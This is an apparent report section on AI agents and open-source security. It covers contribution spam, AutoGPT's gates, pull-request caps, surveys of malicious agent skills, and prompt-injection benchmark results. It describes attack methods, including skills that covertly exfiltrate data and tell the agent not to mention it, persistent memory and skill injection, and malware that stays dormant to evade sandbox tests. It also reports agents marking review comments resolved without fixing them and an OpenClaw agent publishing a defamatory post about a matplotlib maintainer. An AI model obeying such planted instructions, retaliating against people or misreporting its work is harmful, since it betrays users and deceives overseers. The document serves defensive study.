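AI has also made reports of security flaws easier to produce. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at one time. He put the unplanned work at two to eight hours per report.

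OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day, according to Steinberger's figures. The last column and last row of the table below were calculated from his figures by subtraction.

| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published as real flaws | 535 | 14 | 521 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
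| Neither by 30 April | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Steinberger concludes that the more alarming a report is, the more likely it is to be nonsense. He attributes this to incentives, calling a published flaw in such a well-known project a "career trophy". The numbers are consistent with his explanation, but OpenClaw's own maintainers decided which reports were invalid using a trust model they had written, which may account for part of the pattern. Researchers commonly rate a flaw as critical if it lets someone run commands on another person's machine, whereas OpenClaw often treats command-running by its agents and plugins as expected behaviour. A reader who rejects the trust model would classify some of the 95 differently.

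Outside evidence covers only the reports that OpenClaw's maintainers accepted, not the 746 they rejected. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected every security advisory that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. OpenClaw had 629, more than any other project. GitHub's reviewers validate each published advisory and match it to the affected software versions, so the count supports the claim that OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge many real flaws.

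Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate, whereas OpenClaw published 41% of its reports. Stenberg stopped paying for valid reports, and a month later he began accepting reports again without payment. OpenClaw cannot use this method to deter people who want a published flaw on their CV. Steinberger argues that researchers should earn more credit for fixing a flaw than for announcing one.

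### AutoGPT's five gates

Nicholas Tindle, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer, is more cheerful about contributions from agents, which he describes as "somebody else paying for your compute". When he spoke to GitHub in May 2026, AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests, many of them from agents. He explained five requirements the project sets for these contributions. The tests and the licence agreement apply even to a contributor who refuses to cooperate, while the other three requirements depend largely on the contributor's agent following instructions.

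AutoGPT's maintainers first tried better guidelines and a wiki, but these made no difference because agents didn't look for them. The maintainers then placed instruction files named AGENTS.md in the same folders as the code they govern, and added skills that an agent can discover from elsewhere in the project. This helps an honest contributor's agent follow local conventions, but an attacker's agent can ignore the instructions. Even cooperative agents did worse when the maintainers added too many of these files, because irrelevant ones distracted them.

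Pull requests must also follow a template. AutoGPT warns agents that it will automatically close any that don't. It built software to do this, but the warning alone changed the agents' behaviour. Tindle is more lenient with people: "If you don't follow the template, I know you're probably a person". A hostile agent could therefore get more lenient treatment by ignoring the template. The template includes a request for a test plan, worded to prompt an agent to load another skill, start the program and try out the change. This is technically a benign prompt injection, and it works only on agents that accept instructions from the project.

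The test requirements are stricter. AutoGPT's automated checks block a change if the tests run too little of its code, with a minimum of 80% for the backend. A hostile contributor can still pass, because the checks measure how much of the code the tests run, and an attacker can write tests that exercise a back door's harmless behaviour.

A contributor licence agreement sets out the terms on which a project may use someone's work. AutoGPT also uses it to check that a contributor is human, because signing requires a browser and a GitHub login on a separate website. Tindle says agents are bad at signing this way, and most maintainers wouldn't want an agent to have that access to their accounts. If nobody signs within a week, AutoGPT closes the pull request and invites the contributor to sign and reopen it. At best, a signature shows that a person was present once. A human attacker can sign,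 and a careless or malicious operator can give an agent a browser that is already logged in.

The last gate deals with agents that marked a reviewer's comments as resolved without changing any code. A skill now instructs agents to commit the fix and reply with the commit's identifier before marking a comment as resolved. Agents can still disobey or cite a commit that fixes nothing, but the identifier makes this easier to catch if the reviewer reads the commit.

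Tindle reports that AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, and that the usual problem is work that doesn't fit the project's plans. By his account, his gates seem to have solved a quality problem, but none of them checks what a contributor intends. AutoGPT's heavier, eight-agent test system might flag something suspicious, but it is so expensive that the project runs it only on very small or very large changes. An attacker who knows this can avoid it by submitting a medium-sized change.

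### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Contributors can also pressure reviewers. Accounts that may have belonged to Jia Tan's group did this to the maintainer of xz. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent did it to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month.

Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it. Willison recounts that an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance improvement, in response to an issue labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh identified the account as an agent and closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder."

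In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent's 1,100-word post drew on his past contributions and personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and included invented details. The agent later published an apology and kept sending changes to other projects.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. In a statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. It had instructions to find bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack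 or reading it in advance, but left the agent running for six days after it appeared.

The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

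Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved. He reports that GitHub's activity records show the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. That makes it very unlikely that a human typed everything, but the operator could still have sent a short message telling the agent to retaliate. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could also easily prompt it. The rest of the story is hard to check because the operator is anonymous.

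Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, but the community had much less power over the person responsible for the agent. Shambaugh contrasts this operator with Ars Technica, a news site that covered the affair using quotations that AI had fabricated and attributed to him. The site and its reporter apologised publicly because both had reputations to protect. The operator had only a disposable account, which went inactive after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down. Running the agent in a virtual machine had protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, because the agent had permission to publish. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side.

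### Limits, vouching and closed projects

Maintainers have responded to all this by restricting who may propose code, and how much of it.

| Remedy | Who can still propose code | How an attacker can respond | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on open pull requests | Anyone, a few changes at a time | Use more accounts, or put everything into one convincing change | Waiting for a decision before offering more |
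| Vouching | People whom the project trusts by name | Earn a vouch, or take over a trusted account | Finding a sponsor before showing any code |
| Invitation or prior agreement | People whose plan the maintainers accept | Propose something useful and hide the attack inside it | Time spent in discussion that may lead nowhere |
| Closure to outsiders | Existing collaborators | Go after collaborators' accounts, dependencies or the release process | No way in through code |

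The mildest measure is a cap on open pull requests. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to set one for each user who lacks permission to change the code directly (GitHub, 2026). A user who reaches the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests from a user's agent count towards the total, but drafts don't. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Tindle says the cap has made AutoGPT's team want to review pull requests again. This testimonial comes from the vendor's own announcement, but the effect is plausible because contributors have to choose which of their changes deserve attention. GitHub admits that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone who targets hundreds of projects. One person can also get around the cap by using many accounts, as in Douceur's Sybil attack.

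Maintainers can exempt trusted people from the cap on open pull requests. *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026) explains that Edouard Choinière left the exemption list empty when he set a limit for the mapping project GRASS, so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. GitHub plans to let projects grant exemptions automatically, based on signals such as an earlier merged pull request or the age of an account, which is the kind of credit OpenClaw's copiers were collecting.

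Hashimoto's answer is a program called Vouch. According to mitchellh's *Vouch*, someone must vouch for contributors before they can use the parts of a project that its maintainers choose to protect, and maintainers can "denounce" people to block them. Projects can combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Sharing lists saves good contributors from starting again at every project, but it also spreads mistakes, such as trusting Jia Tan, for whom many maintainers would probably have vouched before March 2024.

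Ghostty, Hashimoto's project, accepts AI-assisted pull requests only for issues that its maintainers have already approved, and bans contributors who use AI badly. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes this as a move towards invitation-only contribution. Other projects have gone further. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes pull requests from outsiders, and SQLite, a widely used database, takes bug reports but no outside code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports that PocketBase restricted pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI spam. It also describes a gentler rule at the testing tool Vitest, where maintainers label submissions that seem fully automated and close them after three days unless a real person responds.

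Honest newcomers already find it harder to get code accepted. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,117 newcomers' pull requests for beginner tasks in 30 projects. Maintainers merged 61.9% of them in the study's second year and 42.2% in its fourth. This decline, like the 18% drop that Afroz and colleagues found, could reflect worse submissions, more suspicious reviewers or both.

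Reviewers say they do not object to AI as such. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who said they wanted a limited change, evidence that it works, and a person who will answer questions and take responsibility for it afterwards. When judging newcomers, they gave more weight to conduct during the review than to the contributor's profile. Reviewers may judge more harshly in practice than they say they do in a survey, and some of Raskin's maintainers rejected changes solely because of how they looked. A newcomer can also show good conduct only if the project allows a conversation. For example, one person who knew neither Ghostty's programming language nor how terminals work used AI to investigate its crashes, then asked on Discord whether the team wanted the results. The reports led to fixes for four real crashes.

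Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which remedies they would adopt. The most popular was stricter automated tests, which 73% were likely to use, while 39% were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. Such tests are better at stopping broken code than deliberate attacks. Restrictions on pull requests would have blocked the first step of the attack on Amazon Q, an outsider's pull request that exposed a token. They would not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM, which came through a compromised scanner, or the one Khan demonstrated against Cline, which began with an ordinary issue. GitHub says it is developing similar limits for issues.

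## Counts of malicious skills in public registries

Skills usually reach users without the human review that pull requests get. Several research teams have downloaded large parts of the registries to find out how many skills are dangerous. Their figures range from 0.16% to 46.8%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what each team counted, and much of the rest from which registry it examined and when.

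A flagged skill is one that triggered an automated scanner. A vulnerable skill contains an exploitable weakness, such as an instruction to put a password into a command, even if its publisher meant no harm. A malicious skill is designed to do harm.

### The highest rates count flags

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues gathered the scan results that three registries had published about their own listings. Scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, an index that tests submissions against more than 50 fixed rules. The registries use different scanners, so these rates aren't directly comparable. When the researchers ran the same free scanner, made by Cisco, on skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh, most of the gap between the two disappeared. The scanner flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh.

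The rate also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. In a separate tally for Skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. The more skills a repository has, the more likely it is that a scanner will flag at least one.

Scanners flag so many skills partly because ordinary skills need the same capabilities as harmful ones. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills and found signs of shell commands in 58% and of network access in 57%. A skill that backs up a presentation and one that steals it may both read the file and send it to a server. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75% of them. Most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners. The study did not examine the skills'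 scripts, where an attacker could put harmful code.

Scanners also rarely label a flagged skill malicious. In June, at least one of ClawHub's three scanners had flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, or 39%, according to Xiong and Zhang. All three had flagged only 446. The scanner based on a language model had labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious", while VirusTotal had applied those labels to 4,643 and 210. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) also combines the two labels in reporting a rate above 30% for 26,502 ClawHub skills. These totals consist mostly of warnings and don't measure the share of skills that are malicious.

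### Vulnerable skills

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. The team, from the security company Snyk, found at least one issue in 36.8% of them and at least one critical issue in 13.4%. Many of the less severe issues come with a useful function. For example, 17.7% of the skills read outside material such as web pages or forum posts, where a stranger could hide instructions, and 8.7% had direct access to money, as a legitimate bill-paying skill would.

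Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, supplied a skill with a more serious weakness. Agents using it checked Moltbook's website every few hours and replaced their saved instructions if there was a new version. The Snyk team estimated that whoever controlled the website could therefore have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users.

A similar distinction explains the often-quoted rate of 26.1% from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier paper by some of the researchers who wrote *Do Not Mention This to the User*. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the earlier paper found vulnerabilities in that share of 31,132 skills from two indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Liu and colleagues concede that its method could not distinguish attacks from developers' mistakes. When they searched the same two sites for deliberate harm, they found a rate about 160 times lower.

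### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues narrowed their collection in four steps:

1. In January 2026, they collected 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com. Both sites index files on GitHub.
2. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns seen in known attacks, such as code that collects passwords. GPT-5.2 helped with the instructions, because a fixed search misses unusual wording. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4%.
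3. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. They tried each skill several times, with a limit of 60 seconds. Of the candidates, 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as sending a fake key to an outside server.
4. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable, and 157 met that test.

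The researchers found 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 flagged skills were harmless tools for jobs such as security testing or storing passwords. The registries removed or delisted all 157 after the researchers reported them.

One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each of its skills impersonated a different brand, across 15 industries. All of them contained the same reassuring text about the user's credentials, along with a command that downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. Without this publisher, the rate of malicious skills would have been about 0.07%.

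The researchers sort the attacks into two main types. The 110 skills they call Data Thieves run code from an outside server, usually to collect passwords and keys, while the 16 Agent Hijackers use written instructions to override the user's wishes. Another eight skills combined both methods, and 23 used neither. One Agent Hijacker, an email skill, made the agent send the attacker a hidden copy of every message and included an instruction not to mention this to the user. Another banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

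The publisher with the 85 brands skews the ratio of thieves to hijackers, because it published at least 75 of the 110 thieves. Without that publisher, the split would be much more even.

Intent can also be hard to establish. One of the 157 was a near-copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's file to a stranger's server. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill with the same kind of hidden upload, also through a script called file_backup.py. It traces the skill to a GitHub repository named promptinject-agent-skills, a name that suggests a collection of demonstrations. If the two skills have the same origin, an index had picked up a researcher's example and Liu and colleagues counted it as an attack, though it would still have been dangerous to anyone who installed it.

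### What a 60-second run misses

A malicious skill could stay inactive for the first minute, wait for a particular date or act only on a company's server. It could also detect the container and do nothing harmful there. To see how much they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classified 93.2% of these as dormant malware that their test had not triggered, 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session.

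If those shares held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 3,900 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise from 0.16% to roughly 4.2%. That estimate is much less certain than the count of 157. Nobody observed the supposedly dormant skills doing harm, and a program can have innocent reasons to behave differently on a company's server. The result also fits poorly with the finding that most of the 605 rejected skills were harmless, because those harmless skills alone should make up at least 7% of the unconfirmed candidates, though chance could explain a difference of that size in a sample of 413.

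The researchers reasonably call 157 a lower bound. They did little to check the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, so they could have missed unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### Checking a flagged skill against its project

Holzbauer and colleagues asked how many flagged skills still look suspicious when viewed in the context of the project they belong to. A password-cracking skill is alarming by itself, but less so in the repository of a well-known security tool.

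From 238,180 skills, the researchers selected those that Cisco's scanner rated as high or critical risk and that GPT-5.3 also considered risky. This gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs, because one skill can appear in several repositories. After some exclusions, they drew 3,000 pairs at random and were able to copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and part of its code, after which 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

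The 0.52% is a share of flagged pairs, not of all skills. If that share held for all 8,153 pairs, about 42 would remain suspicious. That total still wouldn't cover every malicious skill in the collection, because the researchers did not apply the test to skills that either tool had passed.

The researchers excluded skills hosted only on ClawHub because they have no GitHub project to compare them with. The result is therefore no reason to worry less about ClawHub, the registry with the most flags.

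The comparison is also cursory, since the model read only up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, plus at most 100 lines from each of three other files. An attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill, or copy a real one and change very little. The presentation skill with three added lines would match its project almost perfectly.

Two people also examined 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. This supports the view that most flags are false alarms, but the sample is small. If one in ten flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about 15% of the time.

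### Snapshots and histories of ClawHub

Counts for ClawHub vary widely, even within a single week. Koi's 341 malicious skills made up 11.9% of the 2,857 on the site at the start of February. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from the security company Bitdefender, of about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk confirmed only 76 of 3,984, or 1.9%, although their collection should have included most of the skills on Koi's list. They explain that they did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Their check for suspicious downloads alone flagged 10.9%, or about 430 skills, which is much closer to Koi's count, so their low confirmed count mainly reflects limited review time.

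*ClawdPwned* found 49 "likely malicious" skills among 2,556. One of them helped its user manipulate Reddit votes from many accounts, which harms other Reddit users. The categories used by Liu and colleagues mainly cover harm to the person who installs the skill, so they would probably exclude a skill that openly helps its user cheat.

Some counts of malicious skills cover only what a registry offered at one moment, while others include skills it has since removed. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the Chinese security company Antiy found 1,184 malicious packages among everything uploaded to ClawHub by 5 February. That is 34% of the 3,498 skills ClawHub then offered, but the percentage is meaningless because most of the malicious packages were no longer listed. Koi's later total of 824 has the same problem, because it includes skills that ClawHub had removed before the registry grew to 10,700.

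Antiy also seems to have used a different unit. It attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu, ClawHavoc's main publisher, but its own timeline of the campaign lists 354 skills from that publisher. For the next-largest publisher, Antiy counts 390 packages, while Zhao and colleagues count 198 skills. In both cases the package count is nearly twice the skill count, which would make sense if Antiy had counted each version of a skill separately.

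Zhao and colleagues ran the largest check of ClawHub for confirmed malicious skills. Their program picked out 2,473 of the 66,157 skills in a collection dated 20 April. They ran those in isolation, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the collection. They describe the skills as publicly available, but more than half of the 627 belonged to hightower6eu, whose account ClawHub had deleted in early February. The collection is also larger than the 65,175 listings that Xiong and Zhang found in June, after two more months of publishing. It probably included archived copies of removed skills. If so, the 0.95% is closer to the malicious share of everything ever uploaded than to a user's risk of encountering a malicious skill in April.

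By 15 July, ClawHub's public records still contained 23 of the 627 skills, of which it had labelled 19 malicious and four suspicious. ClawHub had therefore dealt with nearly all of this group, though the check could not include attacks that nobody had identified.

| Study | Date of data | Registry | Sample | What it counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHub | 16,755 skills collected | Flagged | The registry's own scan results | 46.8% |
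| Xiong and Zhang | June 2026 | ClawHub | 61,990 skills | Flagged by at least one of three scanners | The registry's own scan results | 39% |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | By April 2026 | ClawHub | 26,502 skills | Labelled suspicious or malicious | The registry's own labels | Over 30% |
| *SkillsMetric* | By August 2026 | GitHub | 138,133 skills | Flagged | Automated scoring of instruction files only | 1.75% |
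| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | By January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 31,132 skills | Vulnerable | Automated analysis | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub, full history | 3,984 skills | At least one critical issue | Automated scan | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub, full history | 3,984 skills | Malicious | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
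| Koi | 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 skills | Malicious | Audit of every skill | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 skills | Likely malicious | Audit against a standard list of risks | 49 (1.9%) |
| Antiy | To 5 February 2026 | ClawHub, full history | No total given | Malicious packages | Malware analysis | 1,184 |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 skills | Malicious | Pattern search, test runs and manual review | 157 (0.16%) |
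| Zhao and colleagues | April 2026 | ClawHub, probably with removed skills | 66,157 skills | Malicious | Program analysis, test runs and manual review | 627 (0.95%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March 2026 | Sources other than ClawHub | 2,887 flagged pairs | Still suspicious beside the project | Comparison by a language model | 15 (0.52% of flagged pairs) |

The rates of confirmed malicious skills agree more closely when the largest attackers are excluded. Koi's rate falls from 11.9% to about 0.2% without the main campaign in its count. The rate from Liu and colleagues is about 0.07% without the largest malicious publisher, and the rate from Zhao and colleagues is about 0.11% without the two largest. The headline rates thus depend heavily on how many copies one or two publishers had uploaded by the day of the count.

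Bulk uploading is the easiest part of the problem for a registry to reduce, by limiting how many skills a new account may publish and banning the worst offenders. An attacker could spread the uploads over many accounts, but that takes more work. The remaining 0.07% to 0.2% is harder to deal with. It is probably an underestimate, because researchers can spot 28 copies of one fake updater much more easily than a single, carefully written skill.

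### Abandoned repositories that outsiders could take over

Some skills could turn malicious without their authors editing them. A GitHub repository's address includes its owner's username. When an owner changes username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but the old username may become available to others. An outsider who registers it and creates a repository with the original repository's name can replace the redirect. An index that still uses the old address will then deliver the outsider's files to anyone who installs the skill.

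GitHub blocks the reuse of some names, mainly those of repositories with many downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues registered the abandoned usernames to find out which repository names could still be reused. They entered each repository's name in GitHub's form but stopped before creating it, so the old redirects kept working. They have kept the usernames so that attackers can't register them.

The researchers found seven repositories open to takeover. Five supplied a total of 77 skills on Skills.sh, and the other two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. The Skills.sh entries had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The true number of exposed repositories may be higher, because registering accounts takes manual work and the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. They do not report anyone using this method to attack users.

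Users who read a skill's files and check its author's record, as Vercel advises, can still receive a stranger's code the next time they install it. The researchers recommended that both sites distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

### Listings and installations

None of these rates measures how many people installed a malicious skill. Downloads on ClawHub vary widely between skills. Xiong and Zhang counted 62.3 million in June, with 21.4% going to the most popular 1% of skills and 18.8% to the bottom half. If 1% of listings were malicious, their share of downloads would be about 0.4% if they were as popular as the average skill in the bottom half, and 21% if they were the most popular skills.

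Download counts for particular attackers differ just as much. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one publisher still available in February, with 14,285 downloads, or about 240 each. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, so some of those downloads may have delivered clean copies. The skills would also have appeared harmless in a snapshot taken before the change.

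Download counts probably exaggerate the number of people involved. The median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads, yet 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, so many of the downloads may be automated or faked. Installation counts, by contrast, are too low. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's installation counts out of their analysis because those counts miss installations, and Skills.sh records an installation only when the user's software is set to report it.

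Silverfort's count of executions is the closest thing to a direct measure, but it covers only one harmless test skill, which the researchers had pushed to the top of its category. A registry could provide better figures by using its own logs to publish how many distinct users installed each malicious skill before its removal. Outsiders are losing some of the records they would need to produce such figures themselves. Between March and June, the public archive of ClawHub's files became inaccessible, and the site stopped supplying the text of users' comments.

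## Experiments on agents given hostile extensions

Researchers run experiments to learn what an agent does after loading a malicious skill, since counts of such skills don't measure this. They build an imitation of an operator's computer, plant an attack in it and record the agent's actions. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the framework and how the researchers chose their cases.

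### How a test case works

A test case combines an agent, an ordinary task, a planted instruction or script, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. For the meeting-notes skill, the agent might be OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and the task might be to summarise a transcript. The planted instruction tells the agent to send a copy to an outside address. After the run, a program checks whether the message reached a fake mail server.

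Besides attack success, researchers usually record utility, the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately, so an attack can succeed even if the agent fails the user's task. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks a user wouldn't notice, so it counts an attack as successful only if the user's task also appears finished. It tested nine models on OpenClaw in 42 cases with altered files, memories or skills, and found that agents could do harm while appearing to complete the task. An operator who reads only the agent's final reply could therefore miss the attack.

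### Obvious and ambiguous instructions in skills

The success rule is harder to write when an instruction could be legitimate. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 23 otherwise useful skills and matched them with tasks to make 202 pairs. An agent should never follow 30 of the 71 instructions, such as one to delete the whole file system. Whether it should follow the other 41 depends on context. One of these was to back up each edited presentation to an outside server, which is sensible if the user's company runs the server but theft if an attacker does. The malicious presentation skill that Liu and colleagues found in a registry used a very similar trick, which adds to the suspicion that the skill began as a researcher's demonstration.

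The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its own company's coding agent. The share of obviously harmful instructions that the models followed ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. For the ambiguous instructions, the range was 41% to 79% when the agent had no guidance about what the user allowed. Larger models weren't always safer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 46.3% of the obviously harmful instructions, over five times the rate of the smaller Haiku.

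Because an agent that follows an ambiguous instruction has not clearly done anything wrong, Schmotz and colleagues repeated those tests with a rule in the system prompt that either authorised or forbade the action. Averaged over three models, agents carried out the action in 43.1% of runs when it was allowed and 26.1% when it was banned, so they often failed to take permitted actions and sometimes took forbidden ones. When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent sees at the start of every session, agents broke the ban in 43.7% of runs.

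Attacks worked better when the harmful part was in a script than when it was in plain text. Ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% with plain text, while obvious attacks succeeded 62.8% of the time with a script and 53.7% with plain text. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it first, so even a model trained to recognise dangerous instructions would have had no chance to do so.

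The position of an instruction within a skill also mattered. GPT-5.2 followed 18.3% of the obvious instructions in single runs. When the researchers tried each instruction in five positions, 38.9% succeeded at least once. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of instructions, but an attacker who can upload many versions of a skill gets several attempts.

### Planting an instruction and setting it off

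Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, studied attacks that outlast a single task, like the saved instructions that Palo Alto Networks warned about. OpenClaw saves its working instructions, memories, facts about its user and a description of its personality in four text files, which it rereads in later sessions.

The researchers divided such attacks into two stages. An "inject" case starts with clean files and tests whether outside material can get the agent to write a hostile instruction into one of them or install a hostile skill. A "trigger" case starts with the instruction or skill already in place and tests whether it causes harm during a later task. Each stage had 30 cases for each of the four files and 30 for skills, for a total of 300. Another 30 cases covered ordinary prompt injection within one session.

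On OpenClaw, the average success rate across four models was 65.7% for inject cases and 69.2% for trigger cases. Nanobot, another open-source framework, had rates of 64.2% and 73.5%. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protected environment, still had rates of 56.2% and 50.9%.

NemoClaw's averages leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not work with it. On the three models that worked with both frameworks, OpenClaw's rates were 69.3% and 68.2%, so NemoClaw's protected environment helped somewhat. It made almost no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose trigger rate was 69.3% on OpenClaw and 68.0% on NemoClaw. With GPT-5.4, the trigger rate fell from 44.7% to 20.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed in those cases also fell, from 52.7% to 32.0%. Some attacks may have failed only because the agent was getting less done.

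An attack that begins on a web page has to succeed at both stages. Li and colleagues tested the two stages on different cases, so multiplying the two rates wouldn't give a reliable success rate for the whole attack. For a skill from ClawHub, the user normally completes the first stage by installing it, so the trigger rate is more relevant.

Skills were harder to plant than text in nearly all the frameworks, because the agent had to find a package, sometimes download it, and install it. ZeroClaw, a framework designed for security, was an exception. With GPT-5.4, attacks on its four text files succeeded 0% to 6.7% of the time, but attempts to install a hostile skill succeeded 46.7% of the time. Protecting an agent's memory files is therefore of little use if a web page can still get a skill installed.

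### Why older tests gave rates near zero

The same researchers ran two older tests of tool-using agents, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In both, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time. In the new inject cases on OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 62.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The older tests mostly place the attack in material that an agent reads during a single task. The new ones also target files and skills that a framework loads as guidance, which may make a model more likely to obey. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 30 cases of ordinary prompt injection didn't involve saved files, and attacks still succeeded 23.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and 16.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

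AgentDojo's age may account for some of the remaining gap. It dates from 2024, so model developers have had time to train against attacks like those in it. A low score on a well-known test can reflect resistance to familiar attacks more than to new ones.

The choice of cases also raised the new rates. Li and colleagues had a language model write the cases, then kept only those in which the attack worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After they had generated 1,500 cases, only 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger cases had qualified. Some failed because of faults in the test, such as a missing file, and others because the attack didn't work. Leaving out failures makes the benchmark better at revealing differences between frameworks, but it also raises the success rate on OpenClaw in particular.

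The attacks were chosen because they had worked against DeepSeek in trials, but even against that model their success rates on OpenClaw were 81.3% and 90.7%. The same attack can therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next.

### Separating the model from the framework

The effects of model and framework are clearest in the results for installed skills. The table gives the share of trigger cases in which an already installed hostile skill caused the intended harm.

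| Framework | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 43.3% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Nanobot | 33.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| NemoClaw | 10.0% | 73.3% | Not available | 60.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 30.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 76.7% |
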